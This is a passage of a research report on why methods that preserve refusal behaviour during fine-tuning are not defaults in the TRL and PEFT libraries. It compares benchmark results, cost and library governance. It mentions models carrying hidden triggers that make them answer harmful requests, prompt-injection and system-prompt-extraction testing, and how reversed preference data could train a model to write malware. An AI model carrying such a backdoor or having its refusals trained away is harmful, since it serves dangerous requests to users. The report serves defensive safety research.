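$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

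where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $s(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ above the reference model's. Suppose $x$ asks for malware, $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ is working code. Training then makes the refusal more likely relative to the code. If the user swaps the two answers, the same loss trains the model to write malware. If every pair in the dataset is about billing, the loss contains nothing about malware, and any effect on refusals is accidental.

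A safety-preserving method has to work even when the user is fine-tuning for an ordinary task, such as billing, and isn't thinking about safety. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA both try to limit the damage fine-tuning does to refusals, whatever the task. DPO requires the user to know that safety is at risk and to write or find preference pairs about it.

In one recent project, much of the work lay in the data. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), from Scale AI, which sells this kind of training, describes safety training for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Scale began with SFT on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts from its red team, a group that attacks models to find their weaknesses. To improve how the model behaves when it reasons before answering, Scale also generated synthetic tasks and reasoning examples and continued with DPO.

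Scale tested the result on FORTRESS, its own benchmark, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. The risk score, where lower is better, fell from 25.8 to 15.3 with reasoning on and from 56.4 to 38.1 with reasoning off. SFT accounted for nearly half of the improvement with reasoning on, bringing the score to 20.8 without adding refusals of harmless prompts. The later stages raised the rate of those refusals from 8.0% to 12.5%.

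For another model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, Scale used reinforcement learning to discourage profiling, or sorting and scoring people by traits the model guesses, such as religion. Scale trained it with NeMo RL, NVIDIA's open reinforcement learning library, and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the old and new probabilities of a whole answer instead of each token. Bolt declined 8% of profiling requests before training and 59% afterwards. It declined 54% in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas that weren't in the training data. It still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the tasks. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186.

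TRL includes both DPO and GSPO, so a TRL user already has the algorithms behind these results. The user would still need a red team's prompts and a reward that can tell profiling from an ordinary ranking of candidates by interview score. Scale's figures also come from models that no customer had fine-tuned after the safety training. They show that safety training can strengthen refusals with modest drawbacks, but not whether the stronger refusals would survive a fine-tuning job like the billing company's.

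### The closest methods in TRL

Two of TRL's distillation methods could help keep existing behaviour. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities toward a teacher model's. Hugging Face says this can restore generalization abilities that a model lost during SFT. A user could choose the original aligned model as the teacher and include harmful requests among the prompts, which should restore the model's refusals, but the index has no recipe for this. If the prompts were only about billing, the teacher would have nothing to refuse, so the student would get no direct training in refusal.

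Self-distilled fine-tuning uses a copy of the model as the teacher and gives it the prompt plus extra information, such as an example answer. The student receives only the prompt and writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's. The paper behind this method is about continual learning, which means learning new tasks without losing old abilities. One setting keeps the teacher fixed as the model was before training, so the student always has its starting point as a reference. The trainer is experimental, and nothing in its entry concerns refusals.

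Either method could be used to preserve safety if someone added the right prompts and tested the result. TRL currently ships only the mechanism, so users would have to do that work themselves.

### PEFT protects knowledge

PEFT has no direct counterpart to TRL's paper index, but its LoRA guide describes many variations on the basic method, including the published techniques PiSSA, OLoRA, EVA, rsLoRA, LoRA-GA, LoftQ, CorDA, MiCA and KappaTune. The first five make training faster or more stable, or fit the adapter's starting values to the task. LoftQ reduces the error from storing the model's weights at lower precision. CorDA, MiCA and KappaTune can each help a model keep what it learned before fine-tuning, which is described in all three cases as knowledge or capability.

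CorDA runs sample data through the model and uses the results to split each weight matrix into components, ranked by how much they matter for that data. In its knowledge-preserved mode, the adapter starts from the components that matter least, and the rest stay frozen. Hugging Face reports that this mode reduces the loss of world knowledge and outperforms plain LoRA on the fine-tuning task.

This is close to what SaLoRA does with harmful prompts. A user could give CorDA a set of harmful requests and refusals as its sample data, to try to preserve the parts of the weights that produce refusals. This would need testing, because CorDA sets the adapter's initial weights but doesn't restrict which components of the output the adapter can change later, whereas SaLoRA's added matrix blocks the protected directions throughout training.

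MiCA also starts from a singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, of each weight matrix. It fixes the adapter's matrix $B$ to the weakest $r$ directions in $U$, starts $A$ at zero and trains only $A$. The idea is that the model makes little use of those directions, so new knowledge can go there without disturbing old abilities. However, MiCA is mainly for teaching a model a new subject area. According to the guide, users doing this should apply it to a base model before any instruction or chat tuning, when there are usually no trained refusals to protect.

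KappaTune decides which layers to train. For each weight matrix it computes the condition number

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. A low $\kappa$ means that the matrix treats all directions about equally, and KappaTune takes this as a sign that the layer can absorb new information. It leaves the layers with high $\kappa$ alone because they are more specialized. If refusals depended mainly on those specialized layers, KappaTune might protect them as a by-product, but the guide offers no evidence on this.

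The nine techniques are only part of PEFT. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* also lists LoHa, LoKr, AdaLoRA, IA3, MiSS, several orthogonal methods and a family of methods that train a prompt instead of weights, so the library could still include a safety method outside the nine. The nine do show that PEFT accepts methods that protect something the user's loss doesn't measure, and methods with a preparation step like SaLoRA's. LoRA-GA, for example, typically needs one or two minutes to estimate gradients before training starts.

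The same overview advises users to measure how much knowledge a model has retained, since each fine-tuning step may unlearn some of it. This check is useful, but it can miss a loss of refusals, because a model can retain all its knowledge and still start answering requests that it used to decline.

LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so a user who notices a problem can detach the adapter and recover the aligned model exactly, provided the adapter hasn't been merged.

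### NVIDIA's recipe and Model Risk Bench

NVIDIA comes closest to offering a toolchain with safety included. Its AI safety recipe, which counts as a documented recipe in this inventory, combines open datasets, evaluation techniques and post-training recipes for companies that want to use open models. Alice, a security company that partners with NVIDIA, describes it as a stage after training that applies targeted post-training, safety evaluations and compliance checks. A company could therefore fine-tune a model on its own task and then use the recipe to repair the damage to the model's safety, though this would require another training run.

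Other parts of NVIDIA's collection cover the steps before and after training. NeMo Curator filters large datasets for quality, relevance and safety, though harmless examples that weaken refusals would still pass. The catalogue for NeMo Evaluator, NVIDIA's testing tool, includes garak, which probes a language model for vulnerabilities such as data leakage and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads). Most of the entries around it test coding, mathematics and general knowledge. NeMo Guardrails runs while the model is in use and blocks some attacks that the model might not resist. It protects only the systems that run it, so anyone who downloads just the weights doesn't get the guardrails.

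On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a framework that draws on work by Microsoft and other partners to help companies assess and address a model's risks. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) dates the release earlier, to October, when NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance on the risks of open-weight models. By either date, the framework came out about three years after Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could weaken refusals.

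Model Risk Bench contains shared definitions of risks, tests for them and post-training techniques, according to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company is meant to test a model, train it to fix the weaknesses and test it again. Cisco contributed models and tools for code security, personal data, content safety and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is developing a monitor with NVIDIA to detect harmful intent in a model's internal activity. The monitor could allow more precise responses than a refusal.

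Alice contributed seven sets of tests, which it markets to people who fine-tune open models. In *Fine-Tuned an Open Model?*, Smith (2026) interviewed Elad Duani, a security researcher at Alice, about how the tests work. The user installs NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's open library for training and evaluating models, downloads a test set from Hugging Face and enters the address where the model is running. One command starts the environment, and another runs and scores the prompts.

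Each set has 100 prompts. The seven subjects are deception, sycophancy, inappropriate relationships, political bias, system prompt extraction, copying the model through its answers (model distillation) and token waste. The last three are security tests, which run each prompt several times so that a single odd response can't distort the score. They don't use another language model as the judge. To detect a leaked system prompt, for example, the scorer cuts the response into overlapping pieces and compares each with the original prompt by meaning and shared keywords. A section counts as leaked if the combined score passes a fixed threshold. Duani acknowledged that this method can miss a leak paraphrased in another language.

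These tests would be useful to the billing company, whose assistant has a system prompt to protect. They wouldn't directly measure the damage Qi and colleagues found, because none of their seven subjects is the refusal of plainly harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. FORTRESS measures both those refusals and over-refusal. The user would also have to test the original model, since the fine-tuned model's score alone isn't enough to tell what training changed.

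### What a TRL user would have to add

Hugging Face is one of the evaluation partners in Model Risk Bench, according to Smith, and its hub hosts Alice's test sets. But TRL users have to connect a safety test to a training run themselves. Hugging Face's *Training customization* describes two places where they can do this.

A custom evaluation metric runs on held-out data at regular intervals, for example every 100 steps. It receives the model's raw scores for each token and the correct answers, so it is well suited to measuring how well the model predicts known text. It is poorly suited to measuring refusals, because that usually requires the model to write a full response to a harmful prompt.

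A callback, which is code that TRL runs at set points in training, is more suitable. It could generate answers to a list of harmful prompts, have a classifier grade them and stop the run if refusals fell too far, but the user has to write all of that. The guide's sample callback prints the training log, and its sample metric is a placeholder that always returns 0.0.

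## How does a method get into a library, and what makes one hard to add?

The maintainers of PEFT and TRL have published rules for accepting new methods. The rules are mainly about user demand and maintenance, and neither set mentions safety.

### The written rules

Hugging Face's *Contribute to PEFT* asks contributors to begin with a GitHub issue, a public post that reports a bug or proposes a change. As of July 2025, the proposal had to link to the method's source, usually a paper, and give some evidence of general interest in using it. PEFT declines newly published methods that nobody has asked for. If the proposal is well received, the contributor writes the code and submits it as a pull request, which the maintainers review and can merge into the library. The pull request needs only one working example at first, and the tests and documentation can come later.

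The guide also requires new features to leave existing code working as before, which makes it hard for a new method to start as a default. For example, some models use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, and PEFT 0.18.0 added a setting that keeps the weights identical for both uses when someone trains those layers in full. Hugging Face's *Releases* page for PEFT recommends the setting to most people who do this, but it is off by default for backward compatibility. A safety-preserving method would change the result of every run that used it, so under the same rule it would probably enter PEFT as an opt-in setting, even if the evidence for it were strong.

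Hugging Face's *Experimental* page sets out a four-step route into TRL. A developer builds a prototype outside the main repository, moves it into TRL's experimental module once it is ready for early users, and adds tests and a short example. The maintainers promote the method to the stable part of the library when its interface has settled and the community shows clear interest. Until then, they don't promise to fix its bugs promptly.

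In the TRL v1.0 post of March 2026, Hugging Face says a method's promotion to stable depends on how much work it takes to maintain relative to how much people use it. A method can therefore qualify by being popular or easy to maintain. TRL had more than 75 methods by then, but its stable trainers covered only SFT, DPO, GRPO, reward modelling, RLOO (a close relative of GRPO) and their near variants.

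### Demand before shipping

These rules are circular because a method needs users before a library will fully support it, but most people use only what their library includes. Safe LoRA's code is in its own repository and, according to the project page for *SafeLoRA* (2024), consists of a class to import and a usage example. A TRL user has to find that repository, copy the class and fit it into a training script. Probably few people do, and the low usage then looks like a lack of interest.

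The problem is worse for safety than for accuracy, because a company that hasn't noticed its assistant now answers requests it used to refuse has no reason to open an issue about it. Usage figures would also be much higher for a method that was on by default, because everyone who left it on would count as a user.

The maintainers do make exceptions, or at least accept early evidence of demand. MiCA, which trains along a weight matrix's weakest directions, was introduced in an April 2026 paper, and Hugging Face had documented it in PEFT by August. TRL's experimental module exists partly to admit methods before they have shown demand. Hugging Face argues in the v1.0 post that refusing immature methods would make the library irrelevant within months, while putting them all in the stable part would break the projects built on it. The demand rule can therefore explain why an obscure safety method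 isn't a stable feature of TRL, but it explains less well why none appears even in the experimental module.

### How far a TRL default would spread

TRL has 3 million monthly downloads, about eight times as many as torchtune, the next most downloaded of the nine libraries that Hugging Face compares in the post. A safety-preserving default in TRL would also reach the users of Axolotl and Unsloth, unless those projects overrode it. Hugging Face recalls that before version 1.0, a changed default in TRL could become "someone else's incident". TRL's maintainers have reason to be cautious, because a default that slightly lowered accuracy, or crashed on one type of model, would cause trouble in several projects at once.

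TRL's maintainers deliberately repeat code across trainers rather than build a shared structure, because new research keeps overturning assumptions about what the methods have in common. Large parts of the RLOO and GRPO trainers match almost line for line. If a developer added a penalty for lost refusals to SFT, DPO and GRPO, the maintainers would probably have to keep three copies of it in sync. A safety check that only observes the run would be easier to share, since it could use a callback.

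TRL's maintainers introduced an abstraction called Judge, a common interface for different ways of grading model outputs. People hardly used it because it didn't match how they approached evaluation, and it remains in the repository mostly as legacy code. Hugging Face concludes that it should have shipped the individual graders without the common interface. A general safety-evaluation framework for TRL could go unused for the same reason. This concern applies less to a single concrete test, such as a fixed list of harmful prompts with one grader, which is closer to what Hugging Face now thinks it should have offered.

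A more promising place for a safety check is a feature that Hugging Face announced in the same post. The maintainers plan to have TRL monitor a run and print warnings that a beginner or a software agent can act on. One sample warning recommends raising the batch size from 4 to 16 because GPU memory is only 34% full. Another reports that all the answers in a GRPO group are getting nearly the same reward, which provides no training signal. Hugging Face also wants warnings when a model drifts "off-distribution" or exploits its grader, but none of the planned warnings concerns refusals.

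TRL could in principle add a refusal check. The sample warnings use numbers the trainer already has, but a refusal check needs harmful prompts and a way to score the model's responses. Generating full answers is also slow. With the 330 prompts from Qi and colleagues, 300-token answers and the 2,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, each check would take about 50 seconds. Ten checks would lengthen the 17-minute example run by about half.

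A cheaper check would measure how probable the model finds a stock refusal:

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x_i)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are harmful prompts and $y_{\text{refuse}}$ is a short opening such as "I can't help with that." The model reads this text without generating any. If each prompt with its refusal is 50 tokens long, the 330 pairs total 16,500 tokens. One forward pass over them takes about as much computation as a single training step, or one second, so ten checks would lengthen the run by 1%. The trainer could record $R$ before the first step and print a warning if $R$ later fell by more than a set amount.

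$R$ is only a proxy, because a model can refuse in other words, or begin with a refusal and then comply. Still, recent work suggests that the wording of refusals is useful to track. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) identifies the most informative tokens in the refusal templates of well-aligned models, then constrains the model's logits (its raw scores) for those tokens during fine-tuning. A warning could use the same tokens without changing the training.

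### Sources of friction

Many safety-preserving methods need something that an ordinary LoRA run doesn't have. PEFT and TRL have already accepted other methods with similar needs.

| Extra requirement | Safety-preserving methods | Methods already in PEFT or TRL |
|---|---|---|
| A second dataset | Safety-data mixing, SaLoRA, Surgery | CorDA |
| A second model | Safe LoRA | DPO, distillation |
| A change to the training step | Surgery, Bach and Tran's method | OSF |
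| A change to finished adapters | Safe LoRA | GenKnowSub |

PEFT 0.18.0 added both OSF and GenKnowSub. OSF keeps a model from forgetting earlier tasks by freezing the most important directions in each weight matrix and projecting every update onto the rest. GenKnowSub subtracts general-knowledge adapters from a collection of trained adapters, so that each trained adapter keeps more of its specialty. Safe LoRA also subtracts one set of weights from another after training.

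CorDA and DPO are only partial precedents for safety methods. CorDA's user supplies sample data about knowledge they care about, while a safety method needs harmful prompts. The user would have to write or find these, because a library's maintainers might hesitate to bundle them. DPO by default uses the model the user has already loaded as its reference, but Safe LoRA needs a different file, the base version of that model. The library would therefore have to match each chat model to its base model and handle cases where the developer never published the base model.

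Quantization causes more routine trouble. It stores the model's weights in fewer bits, often four instead of sixteen, so that a large model fits on a GPU with less memory. A new method has to work with several quantization formats, each with its own code. Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/peft issues and pull requests* lists 100 items from mid-2024, and 17 of their titles concern quantization. One item is a report that PiSSA and OLoRA, two methods PEFT had already accepted, failed on quantized models. In April 2026, PEFT maintainer Benjamin Bossan still had an open draft of a general solution, *Generic quantization support for PEFT methods*.

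Safe LoRA would have a similar problem. It uses the difference between the base and chat models' weights, which can be small. Rounding both models to four bits first could introduce errors larger than that difference, so a user who trains on a 5-gigabyte quantized model might still need two full-precision files of 16 gigabytes each.

Sequence packing is a plausible obstacle, though PEFT's histories contain no documented conflict between packing and a safety method. Packing joins several short examples into one long sequence to reduce the GPU work wasted on padding. Surgery's measure depends on the attention sink, which is usually the first token. A packed sequence contains several first tokens, so the trainer would have to find the boundaries between examples and compute the measure separately for each one. Mixing refusals into the data avoids this problem because the trainer treats a packed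 refusal like any other example.

Distributed training, which spreads one job over several GPUs, can break a method that works on a single GPU. This happened to DoRA after it was already in PEFT.

### Two small changes to LoRA

DoRA and Safe LoRA are useful to compare because both modify LoRA, both date from the first half of 2024, and both appear to require only a small change from the user. DoRA takes one extra argument in the LoRA configuration, and Hsu and colleagues call Safe LoRA a "one-liner patch" to the original LoRA code.

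DoRA separates the length of each row of a weight matrix from its direction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, use LoRA to learn the direction and train the length as a separate number. For row $i$,

$$W_i = m_i\,\frac{(W_0+BA)_i}{\|(W_0+BA)_i\|}$$

where $m_i$ is the trained length and the usual LoRA scaling is folded into $BA$. Liu and colleagues report that DoRA consistently beats LoRA on tasks such as commonsense reasoning and following instructions about images, with no added cost when the finished model runs.

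| When | DoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Paper appears; PEFT announces it as an opt-in setting on February 28 | |
| March 2024 | Liu and colleagues' repository records PEFT support on March 20 | |
| April 2024 | Liu and colleagues release their own code on April 18 | |
| May 2024 | | Paper appears |
| Mid-2024 | Users report failures in distributed training | None of the 100 listed PEFT items proposes it |
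| Late 2024 | | NeurIPS 2024 publishes the paper |
| PEFT 0.15.0 to 0.18.1 | Support for another type of layer | No entry in the release notes |
| June 2026 | Still opt-in | |
| August 2026 | | Not among the options in PEFT's LoRA guide |

PEFT shipped DoRA about seven weeks before Liu and colleagues released their own code. The demand rule was already in force, according to an older version of Hugging Face's guide, *Contributing to PEFT*. There was some demand for DoRA. A week after the paper appeared, Sebastian Raschka, who writes widely read machine learning tutorials, published *Improving LoRA*, a tutorial on building DoRA from scratch. It said the method might outperform LoRA "by a large margin".

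Bossan added DoRA to Hugging Face's PEFT library, according to a user's post on Hugging Face, and DoRA's first author answered questions during the review. In the pull request on the PEFT repository, DoRA was off by default and stopped with an error on quantized layers. A reviewer asked whether the code should block unsuitable combinations of settings, and Bossan added a check that prevented DoRA from being used with LoftQ or with Megatron, NVIDIA's system for training very large models. The documentation included a warning that DoRA had a bigger overhead than plain LoRA. PEFT's maintainers merged DoRA while it was still far from complete and extended it to some quantized layers in the next release, according to the notes in Hugging Face's *Support for QLoRA with DeepSpeed ZeRO3 and FSDP*.

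DoRA's formula causes the trouble with distributed training. FSDP, a common distributed training system, splits each weight matrix across the GPUs and reassembles it only when the program calls the layer. Plain LoRA only calls its layers, but DoRA also has to compute the length of each row of $W_0+BA$, and code that reads $A$ and $B$ directly skips the call that reassembles them. PyTorch's own version of DoRA uses a workaround from PEFT. It gets $BA$ by passing an identity matrix through the two LoRA layers as if it were data. Other contributors also extended DoRA, including in a mid-2024 pull request that added it to embedding layers and drew 24 comments.

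The 100 issues and pull requests from mid-2024 contain no proposal to add Safe LoRA, and PEFT's release notes from 0.15.0 to 0.18.1 list neither it nor any other method for preserving refusals. These records cover only part of the period since May 2024, so a proposal could exist elsewhere in PEFT's tracker. If nobody proposed it, PEFT's maintainers never rejected Safe LoRA, and explaining its absence means explaining why nobody proposed it.

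Technical difficulty doesn't explain the difference in adoption between DoRA and Safe LoRA well. DoRA changes the calculation inside every adapted layer at every step, and it broke with quantization and distributed training. Safe LoRA runs once on a finished adapter and avoids most of these problems. It mainly requires the base model's weights and a choice of threshold. A maintainer could reasonably expect Safe LoRA to take less work than DoRA did.

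DoRA is meant to improve the score on the user's own task, while Safe LoRA protects behaviour that the user may not be measuring and can reduce accuracy somewhat. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed DoRA, also promoted it as a possible default replacement for LoRA, and a PEFT maintainer did the integration work. Any of these differences could explain the different outcomes, but comparing only two methods can't show which of them did.

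PEFT can accept a method whose benefit lies outside the user's own task. It added both CorDA and OSF, even though Hugging Face described OSF as "a bit memory intensive". But an outside contributor wrote the code in both cases. The release notes for versions 0.15.0 to 0.18.0 list 14 new methods under 13 headings, counting GenKnowSub separately, and credit all but one to a named contributor.

That work can be considerable. One of EVA's developers, under the username sirluk, contributed the method, which chooses LoRA's starting values from the user's data. The pull request ran to 65 commits (saved sets of changes) before Bossan merged it. Researchers have little reason to do this once a conference has accepted their paper, unless they expect many people to use the result. The demand rule may discourage some of them from asking, which would keep methods out even though the maintainers never rejected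 them.

The most direct test would be to propose Safe LoRA and offer to write the code. If the maintainers accepted, that would suggest that the main obstacle had been a lack of contributors. If they declined, they would probably say whether the reason was low demand, the second checkpoint or something else. A successful addition could also create demand elsewhere, as DoRA's did when a user opened a GitHub issue requesting it in another toolkit and pointed to PEFT's release as a working implementation.

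### Who makes the decision

A small group of Hugging Face maintainers decides what to merge into PEFT and TRL and what to turn on, although outside contributors supply most of the new methods. Bossan alone opened 30 of the 100 PEFT items from mid-2024, ranging from bug fixes to new releases. The maintainers of Axolotl and Unsloth can then expose a TRL setting, hide it or change its default for their own users.

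NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026 but has not yet completed the purchase. If it does, the company that publishes NeMo's safety tools will also own TRL, PEFT and the hub where most users get their models. NVIDIA could then pay engineers to connect its safety tests to TRL and maintain them even while few people used them, so the rule that weighs maintenance work against usage would matter much less. It could equally leave the rules alone, or steer users who want safety features towards NeMo. Because the code is open, anyone who disliked a new default could publish a modified copy without it, but most users would get whatever the standard package installed.

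## Do the methods work well enough, at a low enough loss of usefulness, to be defaults?

Researchers can support a method by showing that it works on one or two models, with a few datasets and well-chosen settings. But a default in a library like TRL has to work on models of many families and sizes, and with data that the library's maintainers never see. Most users won't read about the default or adjust it, so one fixed setting has to suit nearly all of them without making their models noticeably worse.

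The papers that introduce these methods are a poor guide to whether any of them could be a default, because they test the methods in different ways. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 methods from the previous year and found that more than 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other method's paper used. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA both modify LoRA, yet their papers differ in the layers they train, the learning rate, the harmful questions and the model that grades the answers. A maintainer can't rank the methods from such results, and only a few independent groups have tested them under the same conditions.

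### Tests under shared conditions

Li and colleagues, a different group from SaLoRA's developers, ran one such test in their May 2026 survey of fine-tuning security. They used two consumer graphics cards and five Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models of one to four billion parameters, three of them base models and two instruct (chat) models. All the methods shared the same numerical precision and scoring scripts wherever possible, but each kept the main settings from its own paper. Keeping those settings suits the question of defaults, because a library's default would also run at settings chosen on other models and data.

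The table shows results for two methods that act during fine-tuning. The Lisa figures are the share of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful, and the SaLoRA figures are the share of 100 harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Method and training data | Model | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa, film reviews with harmful examples mixed in | Llama 3B instruct | 89.0% | 78.5% |
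| | Qwen 4B instruct | 90.0% | 77.5% |
| | Llama 1B base | 88.5% | 79.5% |
| SaLoRA, Alpaca | Llama 3B instruct | 5% | 1% |
| | Qwen 4B instruct | 1% | 1% |
| SaLoRA, Alpaca with 5% harmful examples | Llama 3B instruct | 96% | 84% |
| | Qwen 4B instruct | 94% | 88% |

Both methods helped when the data contained harmful examples, but most of the damage remained. The results for plain Alpaca are closer to the billing company's situation, and there SaLoRA had almost nothing to fix. The Llama model failed to refuse 18 of the 100 requests before any fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA training reduced that to five and SaLoRA reduced it to one, a difference that could be due to chance.

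Li and colleagues also conclude that Lisa leaves accuracy on the user's task largely unaffected, but their experiment can't show how much Lisa would reduce accuracy for a user whose training had worked. The task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the models in the table scored between 52.8% and 55.4% with or without Lisa. Guessing would score about 50%, so the models had barely learned the task.

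The survey's main conclusion is that a method's success depends heavily on the training settings and on whether the model is a base or an instruct version. The experiments support the claim about model version better than the claim about settings, since each method used the settings from its own paper. The clearest example of the difference between versions is Antidote, which is applied after fine-tuning and deletes weights that contribute to harmful answers. Li and colleagues tested it on models with a hidden trigger that made them answer harmful requests. On a Llama instruct model, Antidote cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded with the trigger from 84% to 44%. On the base version, it raised that share from 64% to 98%, and the share that succeeded without the trigger from 4% to 88%.

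If a defence repairs one version of a model and ruins the other, a library that applies it by default would need to check which version it is working with. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how well a model refuses before applying any defence. A library could do this, but every run would then start with a safety test.

Hossain and colleagues built SafeTuneBed to make such comparisons routine. It provides one interface for datasets, methods and scoring, built on PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries. Researchers add a method by writing one training function and listing its settings. The toolkit includes seven fine-tuning datasets and can mix harmful examples into many of them at a chosen rate. It uses two sets of harmful requests to test safety, the MMLU exam to test general knowledge, and MT-Bench to test conversation.

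In a demonstration, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with ordinary LoRA, Lisa, Vaccine and Safe LoRA. Whether Lisa was safer than ordinary LoRA and Vaccine depended on the training data. After training on harmless data, the models tuned with ordinary LoRA and Vaccine failed to refuse between 12% and 25% of harmful requests, while those tuned with Lisa failed to refuse up to 39%. When 30% of the Alpaca training data was harmful, the failure rate was 18.6% with Lisa and 38.5% with both ordinary LoRA and Vaccine. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 46% with both ordinary LoRA and Lisa.

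Given these results, a hosted service that expects attacks might reasonably choose Lisa, but Lisa should not be the default in a library whose typical user resembles the billing company. SafeTuneBed also stores separate settings for each combination of method and dataset, even for harmless and harmful versions of the same data. This is convenient for researchers, but a library's developers can't choose default settings this way because they don't know in advance whether a user's data will be harmful.

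### Re-testing Safe LoRA and SaLoRA

Safe LoRA is one of the methods that need the least compute, so independent results for it matter most. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues tested it at the National Research Council of Canada in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They trained with TRL and adapted Safe LoRA's official code, so their set-up is close to what a TRL user would have.

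They used four instruct models and four tasks whose answers a program can check: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). For each pair of model and task, they tried four LoRA configurations, saved the model after each of five passes over the data, and picked the most accurate version. They then asked that version 1,840 harmful questions and had Meta's Llama Guard 3 classify the answers.

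The table compares the most accurate Safe LoRA model with the most accurate ordinary LoRA model. Each cell shows the change in task accuracy, then the change in harmful answers, both in percentage points.

| Task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −3.1 / −4.0 | −0.7 / −3.8 | +6.3 / −1.5 | +4.8 / −1.2 |
| Science10k | −8.0 / −2.5 | −4.1 / +3.1 | +1.5 / −5.8 | −1.8 / +4.0 |
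| ARC | −1.0 / −5.9 | 0.0 / −1.3 | −1.0 / −43.0 | +0.8 / −17.1 |
| BoolQ | −0.8 / 0.0 | −0.1 / +2.2 | −0.1 / 0.0 | −0.4 / +1.1 |

Harmful answers became rarer in ten of the 16 cases, stayed the same in two and became more common in four. Accuracy fell by half a point on average, which many users would accept, but the changes ranged from a loss of eight points to a gain of more than six. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose each model from 20 candidates, whereas a user who accepts a default usually trains once and would see more variation.

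The two largest improvements, for Qwen on ARC, are also the least reliable. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and some of the tuned Qwen models gave single-letter answers to the safety questions too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Safe LoRA may therefore have restored the models' ability to write sentences more than it restored their refusals.

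Choosing the safest Safe LoRA model instead of the most accurate one can greatly reduce accuracy. For Llama 8B on GSM8K, the safest model gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for ordinary LoRA, but its accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 68.5% for ordinary LoRA. For Qwen 8B on Science10k, even the safest model gave slightly more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA and was ten points less accurate.

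In many of these cases, ordinary LoRA training also left little damage to repair. It raised the rate of harmful answers above the original model's in 11 of the 16 cases, and the largest rise was less than eight percentage points, excluding the unreliable Qwen results on ARC. Training Qwen 4B on GSM8K reduced its rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 8.5%.

In their survey, Li and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to about half of the adapted layers in models with hidden triggers. On one news-classification task, Qwen 4B's accuracy fell from 90% to 58%, while the trigger still worked almost every time. Hsu and colleagues didn't design Safe LoRA to remove triggers, so that failure isn't surprising. But the accuracy loss matters for any use of the method, because a library's developers would have to choose a fixed number of layers to change without knowing the model or the task.

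SaLoRA's record is also mixed. Li and colleagues found that SaLoRA matched or beat ordinary LoRA in all four tests. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that its reproduction of SaLoRA did worse than every baseline, including ordinary LoRA, and leaves SaLoRA out of its comparison. Poor tuning may explain the worse result, since competing researchers have little incentive to tune someone else's method carefully, but a library's users wouldn't tune it either.

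### Why a safety feature is hard to test

Software libraries rely on automated tests that run whenever someone changes the code. A test for a safety-preserving method might train a small model, measure how often it refuses, and fail if that rate drops too far. This works only if the same code gives roughly the same score each time.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the score varies. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, and repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines choices such as the order of the examples. Including further runs on answers the Llama model had written itself, they saved 150 models and tested them on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

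In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes over Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Testing a single model several times also gave different scores, because the model chose its words partly at random. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly always made the models substantially more harmful, though the size of the increase varied. However, Fraser and colleagues describe the starting models as instruction-tuned but link to the pages of the base versions, so it's unclear how much refusal training the models had to lose.

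A rough calculation shows what this means for a maintainer. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the score between seeds and $d$ the smallest loss of safety that a test should detect. The number of training runs needed for each version of the code is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

if the test is to detect a real loss four times in five and raise a false alarm one time in 20. A nine-point range over five runs suggests that $s$ is about 4 points. To detect a 5-point loss, the maintainer would then need about ten runs of the old code and ten of the new. At 17 minutes a run, as in the earlier cost example, that is more than five and a half hours of GPU time for each change to the code. Most seeds vary less than in this extreme case, and a smaller model would train faster, but a single run still wouldn't be enough.

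It would take a maintainer less work to test only whether the code implements the method correctly. For Safe LoRA, a test could check that the code multiplies the right matrices and leaves updates above the threshold unchanged. That would catch a programming error, but it wouldn't show whether the method still preserved the model's refusals after a change such as a new prompt format in the trainer.

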